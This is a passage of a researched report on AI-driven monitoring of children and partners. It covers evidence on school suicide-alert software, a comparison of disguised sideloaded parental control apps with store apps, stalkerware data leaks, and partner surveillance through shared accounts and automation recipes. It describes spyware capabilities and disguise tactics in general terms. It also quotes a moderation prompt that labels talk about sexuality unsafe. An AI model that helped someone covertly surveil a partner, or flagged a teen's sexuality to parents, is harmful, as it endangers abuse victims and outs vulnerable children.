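District records also leave out the dangers the software missed. In *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, a 2024 TIME essay based on their research at the think tank RAND, Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer wrote that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software overlooked. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring software for suicide risk in schools* concluded that there was too little data to judge how well these tools identify suicidal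 students.

### Do children end up safer?

An accurate alert helps only if someone responds well to it, so accuracy alone doesn't show that monitoring protects children. Bryan and Lurye note that RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, told them that extra alerts won't improve suicide prevention where schools lack counselors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost about $328,000, roughly as much as one more counselor.

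The most favorable result since then comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint. Beacon is GoGuardian's tool for detecting suicide risk. The researchers compared 65 counties where schools had used it for a sustained period with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for region and population.

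If Beacon caused that difference, the effect would be very large. But the study compares counties, not monitored and unmonitored students, and a county that buys suicide-detection software may also be hiring counselors or training teachers. The pandemic may also have affected the two groups of counties differently. The researchers say their data support only limited conclusions about cause.

GoGuardian (2025) claims in its advertising that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students about whom Beacon notified schools, so the company assumes that every one of them would otherwise have come to harm.

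GoGuardian also cites the school district in Neosho, Missouri, which had been losing about two students a year to suicide and reported no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes a counselor there whose doubts ended after a close call. Her experience is good evidence that an alert can bring help to a particular child. The district's totals are weaker evidence that Beacon prevents suicides, because Neosho started community programs at the same time and adopted the software after unusually bad years, when some improvement was likely anyway. The period also overlaps with national changes, such as the opening of the 988 crisis line in July 2022. Suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 23 were 11% lower after the launch than researchers expected, according to PBS News' *988 hotline linked to thousands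 of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*.

*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) used alerts from Bark's school software as its measure of suicide-related behavior. It examined 227 young people and found that those with a severe self-harm alert had also encountered more online risks, including cyberbullying. Bark's Brian Bason co-wrote the study. It links one set of online signals to another and doesn't test whether alerts prevent suicide.

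Little research covers what happens in the first days after an alert from an app that parents buy. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian. For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. In response, 76% asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third searched for dangerous items at home or locked them up, both of which clinicians would encourage. Nearly a third also restricted the child's phone, which a child could easily experience as punishment for being unhappy.

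Most of the parents (62%) said the alert had a positive effect on their overall relationship with the child, and about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. Both figures come only from parents, and a child who has just learned that a parent receives alerts about their messages may describe the relationship differently. The survey had no comparison group and ended within about two weeks of the alert, so it can't show whether the alerts reduced self-harm.

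The sample was also favorable to the app, because the researchers wanted to study responses to apparent risk and left out parents who weren't worried by the alert. They dropped 73 of the 290 parents who had completed most of the survey for this reason, even though an earlier screening question should already have excluded such parents. The remaining parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts each. MMGuardian deliberately makes these alerts highly sensitive, and some are about slang or another child.

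Supporters of monitoring can also point to larger studies that Burke and colleagues cite. In a study that followed more than 6,000 young people from birth, closer parental monitoring predicted less self-harm. In a 2021 federal survey of over 17,000 high school students, those who reported high parental monitoring reported fewer suicide attempts. But "monitoring" in that survey meant that parents usually knew where their children were going and with whom. A mother can know this because her son tells her, and a boy who talks to his mother may be at lower risk for that reason, whereas an app gives her the information even if they don't talk.

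### Should parents ever monitor in secret?

The case for monitoring children secretly starts with what they hide from adults. Groomers often ask for secrecy, and a child who feels guilty or in love may comply. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told their parents. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, reports that many appear to seek mental health advice from chatbots without any adult knowing.

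A child who knows about the software can also avoid it. The Vancouver counselor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". A 15-year-old who has deleted two parental control apps and is planning to meet a man from the internet will probably delete a third if it is visible, which may leave her parents with no app at all.

But some children use visible monitoring to get help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages on a school device knowing that staff would see them. The former superintendent told Bryan and Lurye that the student was asking for help this way. Children can't do this if they don't know they are being monitored.

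Monitoring is also hard to keep secret once the software finds something. A father who learns from a hidden app that his son is suicidal has to ask him about it, and the son will wonder how he knew. The father can admit to the monitoring or invent an excuse. If the boy finds out about the app, he may stop confiding in his father and move his conversations elsewhere, so the family knows less than before. Burke and colleagues warn that lost trust could make children less likely to seek help, especially if nobody had properly told them about the monitoring.

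Alerts can also out LGBTQ teenagers. In Vancouver, they may have outed at least six students to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

The instructions people write for AI can add to this problem. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) told a language model to treat "talking about gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" as clearly unsafe for minors. A boy who told a friend he was gay would meet that definition without being in any danger. If a parental control app used a similar prompt, it would reveal this to his parents in a safety alert.

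School monitoring at least sends alerts to school staff first, rather than straight to the parents. When a gay teenager in Vancouver wrote in an online diary about having homophobic parents, the alert went to staff. A parental control app would have sent it to the parents. If a girl messages her aunt because her father hits her, his app could flag the conversation as violence and send it to him before the aunt has decided whom to call.

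Secret monitoring is therefore easiest to defend when parents have specific evidence of a serious danger, have no safer way to look into it, and stop once they know whether the danger is real. It is much harder to defend as a routine precaution, because none of the evidence above shows that hidden apps prevent more harm than visible ones, and a parent who secretly reads everything for years risks losing the child's trust even if nothing is ever wrong.

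### Open designs and their costs

The simplest way to monitor openly is to tell the child what the software collects and who receives it. The child can then object, correct a misunderstanding or keep a friend's secret off the phone. But the child may also hide dangerous conversations or stop looking for help. After an Oklahoma student learned that her school used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. In Lawrence, students ask each other "Will this get Gaggled?" before they submit work, according to a Washington Post report summarized in the AI Incident Database.

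Alerts without transcripts, such as OpenAI's, protect a child's privacy but are hard to interpret. A mother who reads only "possible self-harm concern" can't tell whether her daughter was joking or planning to hurt herself, and most alerts may be false. She might take her daughter to an emergency room over a song lyric or, after ten alerts, ignore a real one. Human reviewers like OpenAI's may reduce these risks, but they add delay and give strangers access to the chat.

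Another way to check an alert is to ask the child. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this when its software detects possible risk. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot directs them to a crisis line, helps them write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student answers no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. This would clear up many misunderstandings, but a suicidal student who denies the danger could wait up to a day for that review. The system also covers only what students type to that chatbot.

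Some designs leave parents out. Ma and colleagues built MOSafely, a website where teenagers upload their own messages, see what AI has flagged and correct its mistakes. Seven teenagers advised on the design for over a year. The researchers then showed a video of it to 33 online safety experts, who liked the control it gave teenagers but doubted that teenagers would be motivated to use it. Their doubt is reasonable, because a girl who believes that a 30-year-old man loves her is unlikely to upload his messages for a risk assessment. Even if she does, MOSafely works on exported messages, so it may detect the threat only after she has met him.

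Software can also help children while they are messaging. O'Daffer and colleagues describe a feature from Securly, a school monitoring company, that detects harassing language as a student types and suggests reconsidering before sending it. Lu and colleagues had a language model write replies to harassing messages, and raters judged them more helpful than the adolescents' own replies. A calmer reply may stop a quarrel from growing, but it does much less against a groomer, whose messages may not look hostile to the child or the software.

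On-device analysis, in which the phone itself checks the messages, protects the child's privacy from the company. According to Burke and colleagues, MMGuardian's algorithm runs on the child's phone. On-device analysis is probably somewhat less accurate, since the model that Lu's team used is far too big for an ordinary phone. It also does not protect the child's privacy from the parents, since the app can still send them every message it flags.

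Parents can also reduce their access as the child grows up. They might read a ten-year-old's messages with the child's knowledge, receive alerts with short excerpts at 13, and at 16 get only notices about suicide or contact from unknown adults. This gives teenagers the private space they need to make friends and mistakes, but it reduces protection during the years when suicide becomes more common. Parents would also have to learn about a 16-year-old's drug use or abusive boyfriend from the child, because neither would trigger an alert any longer.

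## How different are parental control apps and stalkerware in practice?

Parental control apps and stalkerware collect much of the same data, so the clearest practical difference is whether the app hides from the person carrying the phone. When Maier and colleagues compared 20 sideloaded parental control apps with 20 from Google's store, 17 of the sideloaded apps used a false name on the child's phone and none of the store apps did. Most of the other differences were smaller, and one favored the sideloaded apps.

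### How the researchers compared 40 apps

The researchers entered 15 phrases such as "best parental control apps android" into Google and reviewed the first 60 results for each. Those 900 results mentioned 132 tools, including 44 working Android apps missing from Google's store. Four of the 44 led to another company's product or belonged to one. Of the rest, the researchers kept the 20 whose websites ranked among the million most popular. Bark's site ranked highest and was about as popular as Nintendo's German site. Eleven of the 20 apps had no free version or trial, so the researchers bought them for €23 to €60 each.

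The researchers chose the store apps with the most downloads from the same searches. They left out apps for a single service, such as YouTube Kids, and two that did little beyond location tracking. Life360, a location-sharing app for families, had the most downloads, at over 100 million.

Testing ran from May to November 2024. The team first examined each app's code to see which permissions it requested and which trackers it contained. A tracker is a piece of another company's code that reports how people use an app. The researchers then installed each app and spent about half an hour using the phone as an ordinary owner would, browsing, texting, calling and taking pictures, while they recorded what the app sent over the internet. They also read the privacy policies word by word and checked the apps against a list of known stalkerware.

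These are the main results from Maier and colleagues. "Dangerous" is Android's own label for permissions that protect private data, such as location or the microphone.

| Measure | 20 sideloaded apps | 20 store apps |
|---|---|---|
| Average permissions requested | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Average "dangerous" permissions | 21 | 11.8 |
| Apps using the accessibility service | 20 | 14 |
| Apps with a disguised name | 17 | 0 |
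| Apps matching a stalkerware indicator | 8 | 3 |
| Apps with no function specific to parenting | 5 | 0 |
| Apps with a privacy policy that covers them | 10 | 19 |
| Average number of trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

### What separated the two groups

mSpy requested the most permissions, 70 in all, of which 31 were dangerous. But the two groups overlapped. Nine of the sideloaded apps requested no more dangerous permissions than MobileFence, a store app with 19. Life360 requested 18, the same number as XNSPY, which appears on lists of stalkerware. A high count may also reflect careless programming, because developers often add permissions they don't need to avoid crashes. Some apps in the study could control the flashlight or change the phone's dictionary, neither of which helps anyone monitor a child.

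The sideloaded apps and the store apps differed more in their monitoring features. Only sideloaded apps logged keystrokes, recorded the screen or let someone turn on the camera remotely. Hoverwatch took a picture with the front camera every time someone unlocked the phone. All 20 sideloaded apps advertised social media monitoring, compared with four of the store apps.

The disguised apps had names like "System Service" or "WiFi Service", often with an icon that resembled the phone's settings. (The paper's text lists WebWatcher as undisguised, but a table lists it as disguised.) Google bans such disguises from its store. Seventeen of the 20 store apps also had some safeguard against secret use, such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was on. The sideloaded apps largely lacked such safeguards. Any they had relied on what the buyer typed in, so a man could falsely state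 that the phone belonged to his daughter.

Five sideloaded apps (Cocospy, FlexiSPY, Hoverwatch, Kidstracker and WebWatcher) had no function specific to parenting, even though the researchers defined such functions broadly. Their list included time limits and homework tools, but also keyword detection and alerts when a phone enters or leaves an area, which a jealous partner could also use. The five apps therefore offered parents almost nothing except surveillance.

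Twelve sideloaded apps advertised that they could monitor dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, which have a minimum age of 18. A mother might want this if her 15-year-old had lied about his age to join. But most people on Tinder are adults, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the monitoring apps' makers are also trying to attract customers who want to monitor a partner.

Store apps were almost as hard to remove as sideloaded ones. Both groups used administrator rights, and 13 sideloaded and 14 store apps could also draw over other apps, mainly to hinder attempts to uninstall the monitoring app. A teenager might therefore know which app was monitoring her but be unable to remove it.

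### What an indicator match means

Maier and colleagues checked each app's web domains and server addresses against TinyCheck's list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses or file signatures, that point to known surveillance products. TinyCheck is a free tool that looks for these traces in a phone's internet traffic. Women's shelters use it because it can check a phone without touching it. Kaspersky's researchers and outside specialists supply much of the list.

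A match therefore means only that somebody had already listed the company's servers, not that the researchers caught the app spying in secret or that most of its buyers are stalkers. TinyCheck doesn't distinguish between stalkerware and dual-use apps, which helps explain why Life360 matched. A woman at a shelter needs to know if her phone is sending data to Life360, because her husband may be able to see where she is. But the same match on a teenager's phone may mean only that the family shares its locations.

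The number of matches also depends on who wrote the list. TinyCheck's list matched 8 of the 20 sideloaded apps, while one from Echap, a hacker collective that fights sexual violence, matched 16. Neither group explains its criteria in detail, so it is hard to say which number is more accurate.

TinyCheck's list probably misses some stalkerware too. All eight sideloaded apps it matched used a disguised name, but so did nine that it didn't match. One of the nine, EvaSpy, fetched data from a server folder named after TiSpy, which was on the list. The two products may share an operator or equipment, even though only TiSpy would set off a warning. TinyCheck also matched only 3 of the 24 sideloaded apps that the researchers didn't test, perhaps because the people who compile such lists hear about popular products first.

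### Does sideloaded mean stalkerware?

The table makes it reasonable to suspect that most of the sampled parental control apps from outside Google's store are stalkerware, but Bark is a clear exception. It appeared under its own name and icon, matched nothing on TinyCheck's list and requested 14 dangerous permissions, fewer than Life360 or MMGuardian, which are both in the store.

Kidlogger is harder to classify. It also used its own name and icon, so a child would know it was there, and it matched nothing on the list. But it closed the phone's settings page whenever someone tried to open the details they would need to remove it, and it sent sensitive data over the internet without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the connection could read it.

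The store apps don't fit the rule either. Life360, Pingo and Spy Phone all matched TinyCheck's indicators. Maier and colleagues also name three matching store apps from outside their sample: Find My Kids, KidsGuard Pro and mLite. Google's rules keep disguised apps out of its store, but a controlling man can use a visible app too.

Sideloading is still a useful warning sign. The researchers searched as an ordinary parent would, without mentioning spying or secrecy, and 17 of the 20 most popular sideloaded products they found were disguised. The same number came with instructions to switch off Google Play Protect, the security scanner built into most Android phones. A parent who follows those instructions leaves the child's phone more exposed to other malicious software.

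A sample of 40 Android apps from 2024 isn't enough to describe the whole market. It excludes iPhones and monitoring through cloud backups, and someone searching for ways to catch a cheating wife would probably have found different products. The researchers ranked sideloaded apps by the popularity of their websites, which is only a rough guide to how many people use them. Half an hour of testing could also miss functions that start later. Above all, the study has no data on buyers, so it doesn't show what share of mSpy's customers are parents.

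### What companies do with the data

Concern about store apps began with their handling of children's data. Maier and colleagues cite *Angel or Devil?*, a 2020 study of Android parental control apps by Feal and colleagues. It found that 34% of the apps sent personal information without appropriate consent and 72% shared data with other companies without mentioning this in their privacy policies.

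Later research suggests that outside code remains common. Maier and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues that found trackers in 81% of family apps, though that study covered children's apps in general. In tests by Maier and colleagues, store apps had more than twice as many trackers as sideloaded ones, and the location app iSharing had nine. Most of these trackers help developers fix crashes, improve the app or measure their advertising.

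It is unclear whether store apps now share less data than they did in 2020. Of the 20 that Maier and colleagues tested, 17 had policies that disclosed sharing data with others, and 12 identified a recipient. But the researchers couldn't decrypt the traffic to the trackers, so they couldn't check the policies against what the apps sent.

The sideloaded apps had fewer trackers, but their vendors disclosed far less. Every vendor had a privacy policy on its website, but ten of those policies covered only the website, not the app. mSpy sent the phone's location to Amplitude, a company that analyzes how people use software. Kidlogger and TheOneSpy sent sensitive data as readable text, and FlexiSPY used its own encryption, which earlier research had shown could be broken. None of the store apps had these faults.

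In both groups, whoever opened the account controls the data in practice. No policy gave the monitored person a way to see or delete what the company had collected. A girl whose parents start monitoring her at 11 can't have the records erased when she turns 18 unless she takes over the account or persuades the company to help. When Maier's team sent its findings to all 20 vendors of sideloaded apps, only two replied.

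### A record of leaks

Companies that sell covert monitoring have often failed to protect the data they collect. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, TechCrunch reporter Whittaker counts at least 26 operations that have been hacked or have otherwise exposed data since 2017. Whittaker began this work in early 2020 and was writing five years later, so the count appears to predate a 2026 leak at the Ukrainian company Struktura, which would bring the total to at least 27.

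At least six of the 20 sideloaded apps in Maier's sample have been involved in a leak: mSpy, Cocospy, SpyX, uMobix, XNSPY and FlexiSPY. This report has no similar count for ordinary parental control companies, so this doesn't prove that those companies are more careful. Maier and colleagues mention a monitoring app for teenagers' phones that leaked thousands of passwords in 2018.

mSpy's 2024 leak was one of the largest. According to Have I Been Pwned's *mSpy (2024) Data Breach*, hacktivists published 142 gigabytes of user data and support tickets, along with 176 gigabytes of attachments. The files contained 2.4 million email addresses, and most of the tickets came from people who wanted help installing the software on someone's phone. Customers had attached pictures of credit cards and financial transactions, and some attachments were nude selfies. SC Media reports that the records went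 back to 2014 and that some tickets concerned senior American military officials. The data came from mSpy's customer support system, which ran on software from another company, Zendesk.

In February 2025, a flaw in three related apps, Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie, let outsiders see messages, photos and locations from monitored phones and obtain about 3.2 million customers' email addresses, according to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025). Malwarebytes' *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025) attributes 1.81 million of these addresses to Cocospy. The flaw was so easy to exploit that TechCrunch and the researcher who found it withheld the details. By May, the company behind the apps had taken them offline without explanation.

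Catwatchful, an Android app, leaked its victims' data in June 2025. Its makers had sold it as a tool for parents, according to Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data*. The security researcher Eric Daigle installed it on a test phone and found that it worked unusually well. He writes in *taking over 60k spyware user accounts* that it could take a photo or record sound almost instantly without alerting the phone's owner.

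The company was much less careful with its own database. SecurityWeek reports that Daigle could extract the logins and unencrypted passwords of all 62,050 accounts, along with details linking the accounts to phones. The company held data from 26,000 monitored devices, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Data Breach Reveals Catwatchful 'Stalkerware' Is Spying On Thousands of Phones*. Anyone with a customer's password could have signed in and seen whatever that customer saw.

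A hacktivist known as "wikkid" found a simple bug in Struktura's website and used it to copy about 536,000 lines of customers' payment records, according to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*. Each line held an email address, the product, the price and the last four digits of a payment card. *Stalkerware Data Breach* (Apostol, 2026) lists uMobix, Geofinder and Xnspy among the products. Some customers probably paid more than once, so there may be fewer customers than lines. The reports don't mention any messages or photos from monitored phones.

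### Why a leak harms children and partners alike

A monitoring company may store messages from children and spouses on the same server, so a hacker who breaks in can steal both. Maier and colleagues describe a 2018 hack of two stalkerware companies that exposed people's private texts. One text read "You cheated....smh...", while others appeared to come from children writing about problems at school.

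A child's leaked location history could show a stranger where she lives, which school she attends and when she walks home. If she once sent a boyfriend a nude photo, the app may have copied it, and her parents would have helped expose it to strangers. An app can also keep a child's data until she is an adult. According to Security Affairs' *A flaw in Catwatchful spyware exposed logins of +62,000 users*, some of the Catwatchful data dated back to 2018, so a child who was 12 then would have been 19 when it leaked.

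A woman whose partner monitors her may already have lost her privacy to him, and a leak of the monitoring data could expose her messages to blackmailers, her employer or her relatives. If she has fled to a shelter with her phone, the leak could also reveal the shelter's address to people who would pass it on to him.

The child and the woman are unlikely to hear about the leak, because the company's customer is the person monitoring them. Most of the email addresses in these leaks probably belong to buyers, so warnings go to them. Have I Been Pwned treats the mSpy and Catwatchful leaks as sensitive and shows the results only to an address's owner. This protects people from public exposure, but it also prevents a woman from looking up her husband's address to find out whether he bought the software.

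Leaks also expose people whom nobody meant to monitor. Fowler (2026), in *Celebrities’ and influencers’ private communications exposed in stalkerware data breach*, reports finding a database that apparently came from stalkerware on a celebrity's phone. According to Tarre (2026), in *Celebrity stalkerware leak exposes private messages online*, the database had no password and contained 86,859 images, including screenshots of chats on WhatsApp, Instagram and other services. Bîzgă (2026), in *Stalkerware data leak exposes private screenshots linked to celebrities and influencers*, notes that the screenshots also revealed conversations with other celebrities and media figures. A leak from a monitored teenager's phone could likewise expose private messages from any friend who wrote to her.

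### What AI services could add

Children's conversations could also leak from an AI company that stores them. In the mSpy leak, the data escaped through a customer support system rather than the app, which shows that an outside service can be the weak point. None of the leaks above is known to have involved an AI service.

The AI's output could also make a leak more harmful. A thief who steals a year of a teenager's messages has to read through many ordinary conversations to find anything sensitive. If the company also stores its alerts, the thief can search them for "self-harm" or "sexual content" and immediately find the children who would be easiest to blackmail or manipulate. Summaries would also reveal who their friends are and what they quarrel about.

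A leak would also expose false positives. Suppose an app wrongly flags a boy's song lyrics as a threat of violence. His mother can open the chat and see the mistake, but an employer or classmate who found only the alert years later would see his name beside the word "violence" and have no easy way to check.

This extra harm is smaller if the full messages leak too, because thieves can run stolen text through a language model themselves. AI could even reduce the damage from a leak if companies used it to store less data. mSpy needs to store whole conversations because its customers read them. An app that only sends alerts could scan each message, delete the harmless ones and keep a few short extracts, leaving much less to steal. Analysing messages on the device would leave even less.

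Buyers can rarely tell which of these designs they are getting. Half of the sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested had no privacy policy for the app itself, so parents couldn't have learned from one whether an AI company was reading their child's messages or how long it kept them.

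## How is the same software used against partners?

A man who monitors his wife can usually get into her phone without hacking it. He may know her passcode, own the phone, pay the bill or be able to frighten her into unlocking it. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, call these intimate threats and argue that security specialists have neglected them. They cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart home security, which together considered 29 kinds of attacker but hardly ever a domestic abuser.

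Passwords work well against strangers but do little against a partner who has watched the owner type hers every day for years and knows the answers to her security questions, such as the name of her first pet. If he doesn't know the passcode, he can demand it, and she may decide that refusing is more dangerous than giving in. He also needs no technical skill. Researchers call an attacker who uses only a phone's ordinary menus "UI-bound."

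Someone who monitors a partner may have mixed motives. In one of Levy and Schneier's examples, a man wants to see when his wife is on her way home so he can start dinner, but he also wants to make sure she isn't near a particular person's house.

A child's device can also expose the other parent. Levy and Schneier report that traveling parents commonly use a baby monitor to check whether their partner has put the baby to bed properly. After a separation, a father who tracks his daughter's phone can learn her mother's new address. If the app copies messages, he can also read what her mother writes to her, such as when she is working late, who will collect the girl from school, or whether a new boyfriend is coming to dinner. He is using a parental control app on his own child, as its maker intended, so nothing about the software would reveal that he is really watching his former wife.

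### What people ask for on infidelity forums

Most research on intimate partner surveillance relies on victims' accounts. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) instead studied people who wanted to do the monitoring, using more than 200,000 posts from five public English-language forums. Two of the forums were almost entirely advertising for spyware. In one, two accounts wrote 89% of the posts, with one repeating an advertisement and the other replying with messages such as "Hi". The researchers concluded that the seller was trying to push its product up the search results.

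The other three forums served people dealing with infidelity. The researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each and found that 370 of the 750 discussed using technology to monitor a partner. The share was 78% in a forum on "investigative equipment", 51% in one on detecting deception, and 18% in a large support group on Reddit.

Many people had come for sympathy, but in about a third of the 370 threads, other users encouraged them to start monitoring or to go further. One person asked for advice, writing that they couldn't believe what their relationship had come to. An hour later, another user recommended "full snoop mode", which meant putting a recorder in the car, installing spyware on the computer and searching through emails. The researchers found only a handful of threads in which users talked someone out of monitoring, for example by asking when the snooping would ever stop.

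Posters generally wanted to read old messages, follow a partner's current activity or identify a suspected lover. The advice covered hidden recorders, location trackers, private investigators and products marketed for parental control, including whether the paid versions were worth buying. Some of the advice involved no technology. One user suggested telling a wife that she must be cheating if she wouldn't show what was on her phone. In many of the threads about demanding access, a partner who had once been suspected was still sharing everything months or years later.

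Forum posts can't show how many people followed the advice, and people who post about infidelity may differ from other abusers. Some posters were clearly in distress. But the threads remain public, and the forums that publish viewing figures had received about 30 million views.

### How many apps could do it?

Someone who took this advice would have had plenty of apps to choose from. In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues searched Google's store as an abuser might, with phrases such as "track wife's location", and then ran the searches that the store suggested. They found 2,473 dual-use apps. A team from the security company NortonLifeLock and two American universities started instead from the company's anonymized data. According to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Researchers find more than 1,000 “creepware” apps on Google Play*, the team found more than 1,000 apps that people could use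 for stalking or harassment, and Google removed over 800 of them.

*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2018 search to 15 languages and 27 countries, and collected 51,868 apps over 47 days in spring 2020. Later papers give its count of dual-use apps as either 854 or 3,988. Both figures come from the original paper, but they measure different things.

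The researchers used a classifier to score every app's description, then checked 350 apps in each language by hand and counted 854 different dual-use apps. They estimated that the whole collection contains 3,988 by multiplying the number of apps the classifier had scored as likely to be dual-use (8,226) by the average share of such apps that had proved to be dual-use (41.7%). That calculation gives about 3,430, so the estimate is best read as between three and four thousand.

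Only three of the apps the researchers identified openly mentioned spying on a partner. The rest had descriptions about finding lost phones, recording business calls or keeping track of family, so a ban on advertising partner surveillance would miss nearly all of them. Examining the apps' code was also unreliable, since the researchers' best program was correct for 60% of the apps it flagged and missed 30% of the dual-use ones. For example, it wrongly flagged an app that helps people find a lost phone by making it respond to claps and whistles.

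The number of dual-use apps in the store seems to have fallen. English searches set to the United States found 2,473 in 2018 and 563 in 2020, by which time 2,062 of the earlier apps had disappeared from the store. The actual fall is probably smaller, because the 563 includes only apps that the researchers checked by hand. They estimated that their English searches across eight countries found 1,120 dual-use apps in total.

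Google Play also seemed to block some searches about tracking a partner, but unevenly. It returned no results for 56% of the English phrases the researchers started with (their summary gives 80%), and it blocked none in nine of the 15 languages. The store also suggested some searches of this kind, including the Spanish for "track your husband".

### How sellers address both markets

After the StealthGenie prosecution, sellers had a reason not to openly promote their software for spying on partners. Citizen Lab examined the marketing of leading products in 2018 and 2019 and found that many were still marketed to jealous spouses. The visible text on mSpy's page about WhatsApp was about protecting children, but hidden text recommended the product to "spouses who want to spy on their significant others".

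Other companies made the same pitch openly. All but two of the companies in the study had material about monitoring a partner on their websites, blogs or social media. FlexiSPY's blog described tracking the calls and texts of a woman who seemed to have resumed an affair. Highster Mobile listed apps that a cheating boyfriend or husband might use and recommended its own software for seeing inside them. Hoverwatch named spouses among the people a customer could monitor and added that "how to use the tool is up to you."

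This makes it hard to tell who the customers are. Citizen Lab also analyzed 13,878 search terms that led people to nine companies' websites. About 92% mentioned no relationship, only spying in general or a particular phone or app. Of the rest, 628 referred to children and 128 to partners. However, 585 of the terms about children led to TeenSafe, and 127 of those about partners led to TheTruthSpy. The totals mostly reflect how those two companies presented themselves, so they don't show that parents are the main market.

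ASPI's *Digitally watched without consent* (2026), a commentary from an Australian think tank, says that Australian police charged a man in 2022 with selling spyware to more than 14,500 people in 128 countries. Police identified 201 buyers in Australia, and 14 of them had domestic violence orders against them, which courts issue to protect victims. Eleven had bought the software while an order was in force or within two years of one. The 14 make up about 7% of the Australian buyers, but the share of abusers could be much higher because many victims never go to court.

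### Offers on Telegram

Some of this trade now takes place on the messaging service Telegram. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 2,788,751 messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels between December 22, 2025 and February 10, 2026 for *Harassment As Infrastructure*, published in April 2026. The messages came from 24,671 accounts. Members used the groups mainly to exchange sexual images of women, including their own girlfriends, wives and former partners, without the women's consent.

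Some of the messages were offers to spy on people. One Italian seller promised access to a woman's chats, photos and camera without her noticing. Another advertised a Telegram bot (an automated program inside the app) that would look through a woman's photo gallery. A third offered to break into social media accounts and spy on the customer's partner.

The investigation doesn't show how many people bought these tools, and some of the offers may have been scams. Later accounts have made the trade look larger than the evidence supports. ASPI writes that thousands of men flocked to Telegram groups to buy spyware, and that the messages contained more than 18,000 references to surveillance tools. That number appears to be a count of the words "spy" and "espiada" (Spanish for "spied on"), which AI Forensics lists under hidden-camera material. Most of those messages were probably about secretly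 filmed videos, and nobody has established how many of the 24,671 accounts wanted spyware.

The groups also give men somewhere to trade what they take from a partner's phone. Sellers charged €20 to €50 for lifetime access to collections of images, so photos copied by a monitoring app could reach thousands of strangers. Telegram closed several groups during the investigation, but they reopened under the same names within hours. AI Forensics' *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (2026) reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into Telegram later in April, and that more than 80 organizations and experts asked the European Commission to do the same.

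### Monitoring without a monitoring app

A partner may not need to buy anything. The holder of a family phone plan can usually see which numbers the other person calls and texts, but not the content of the messages. Some phone companies also offer family location services. On a forum that Tseng and colleagues studied, one woman said such a service had helped her prove her husband's affair.

Shared accounts can reveal the messages themselves. If a couple once set up a tablet with one person's account, that person's texts may keep arriving on it. Levy and Schneier mention a governor of Alabama whose messages to his lover appeared on his wife's iPad. This kind of surveillance doesn't require planning, and a couple may forget the account is connected until one of them picks up the tablet.

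Many chat services also let people open their account on a second device, such as a laptop. If a woman's partner controls that laptop, he can keep reading her new messages without touching her phone again. Her phone contains no monitoring app, so deleting suspicious apps won't help. Even a new phone may not end the surveillance if she signs in to the same account.

Phones can also carry out tasks automatically. Apple's Shortcuts app, for example, lets people create a "recipe" that silences the phone when they arrive at work. In *Abusability of Automation Apps in Intimate Partner Violence*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues tested whether recipes could function as spyware. On an iPhone, the recipes fully reproduced 22 of 45 functions of the spyware FlexiSPY and partly reproduced another nine. They could report the phone's location and copy photos, with few signs that they were running.

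The researchers then used a large language model to examine 12,962 recipes published online. It flagged 1,014 as usable for abuse, but only 21 of these for surveillance. It flagged far more for taking control of a phone's settings (656) or sending messages in the owner's name (340). When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that nine of the 21 surveillance flags were wrong, which leaves at most 12. They found no recipe that its maker had explicitly advertised for abusing a partner.

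Public collections don't include recipes that people make themselves or send privately, and people are interested in these. A post on the Chinese social network Weibo about using Shortcuts to follow a partner's location had more than 32.5 million views. Two of the researchers volunteer at an organization that helps abuse survivors, where they saw a case in which a recipe closed apps such as Google Maps whenever a survivor opened them. The recipe was probably first made to help parents limit a child's phone use.

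The researchers reported their concerns to Apple, which replied that the attacks require physical access to the phone and recommended a strong passcode. A strong passcode can help against thieves, but it doesn't protect a woman whose husband knows it or can make her enter it.

### What AI would give a controlling partner

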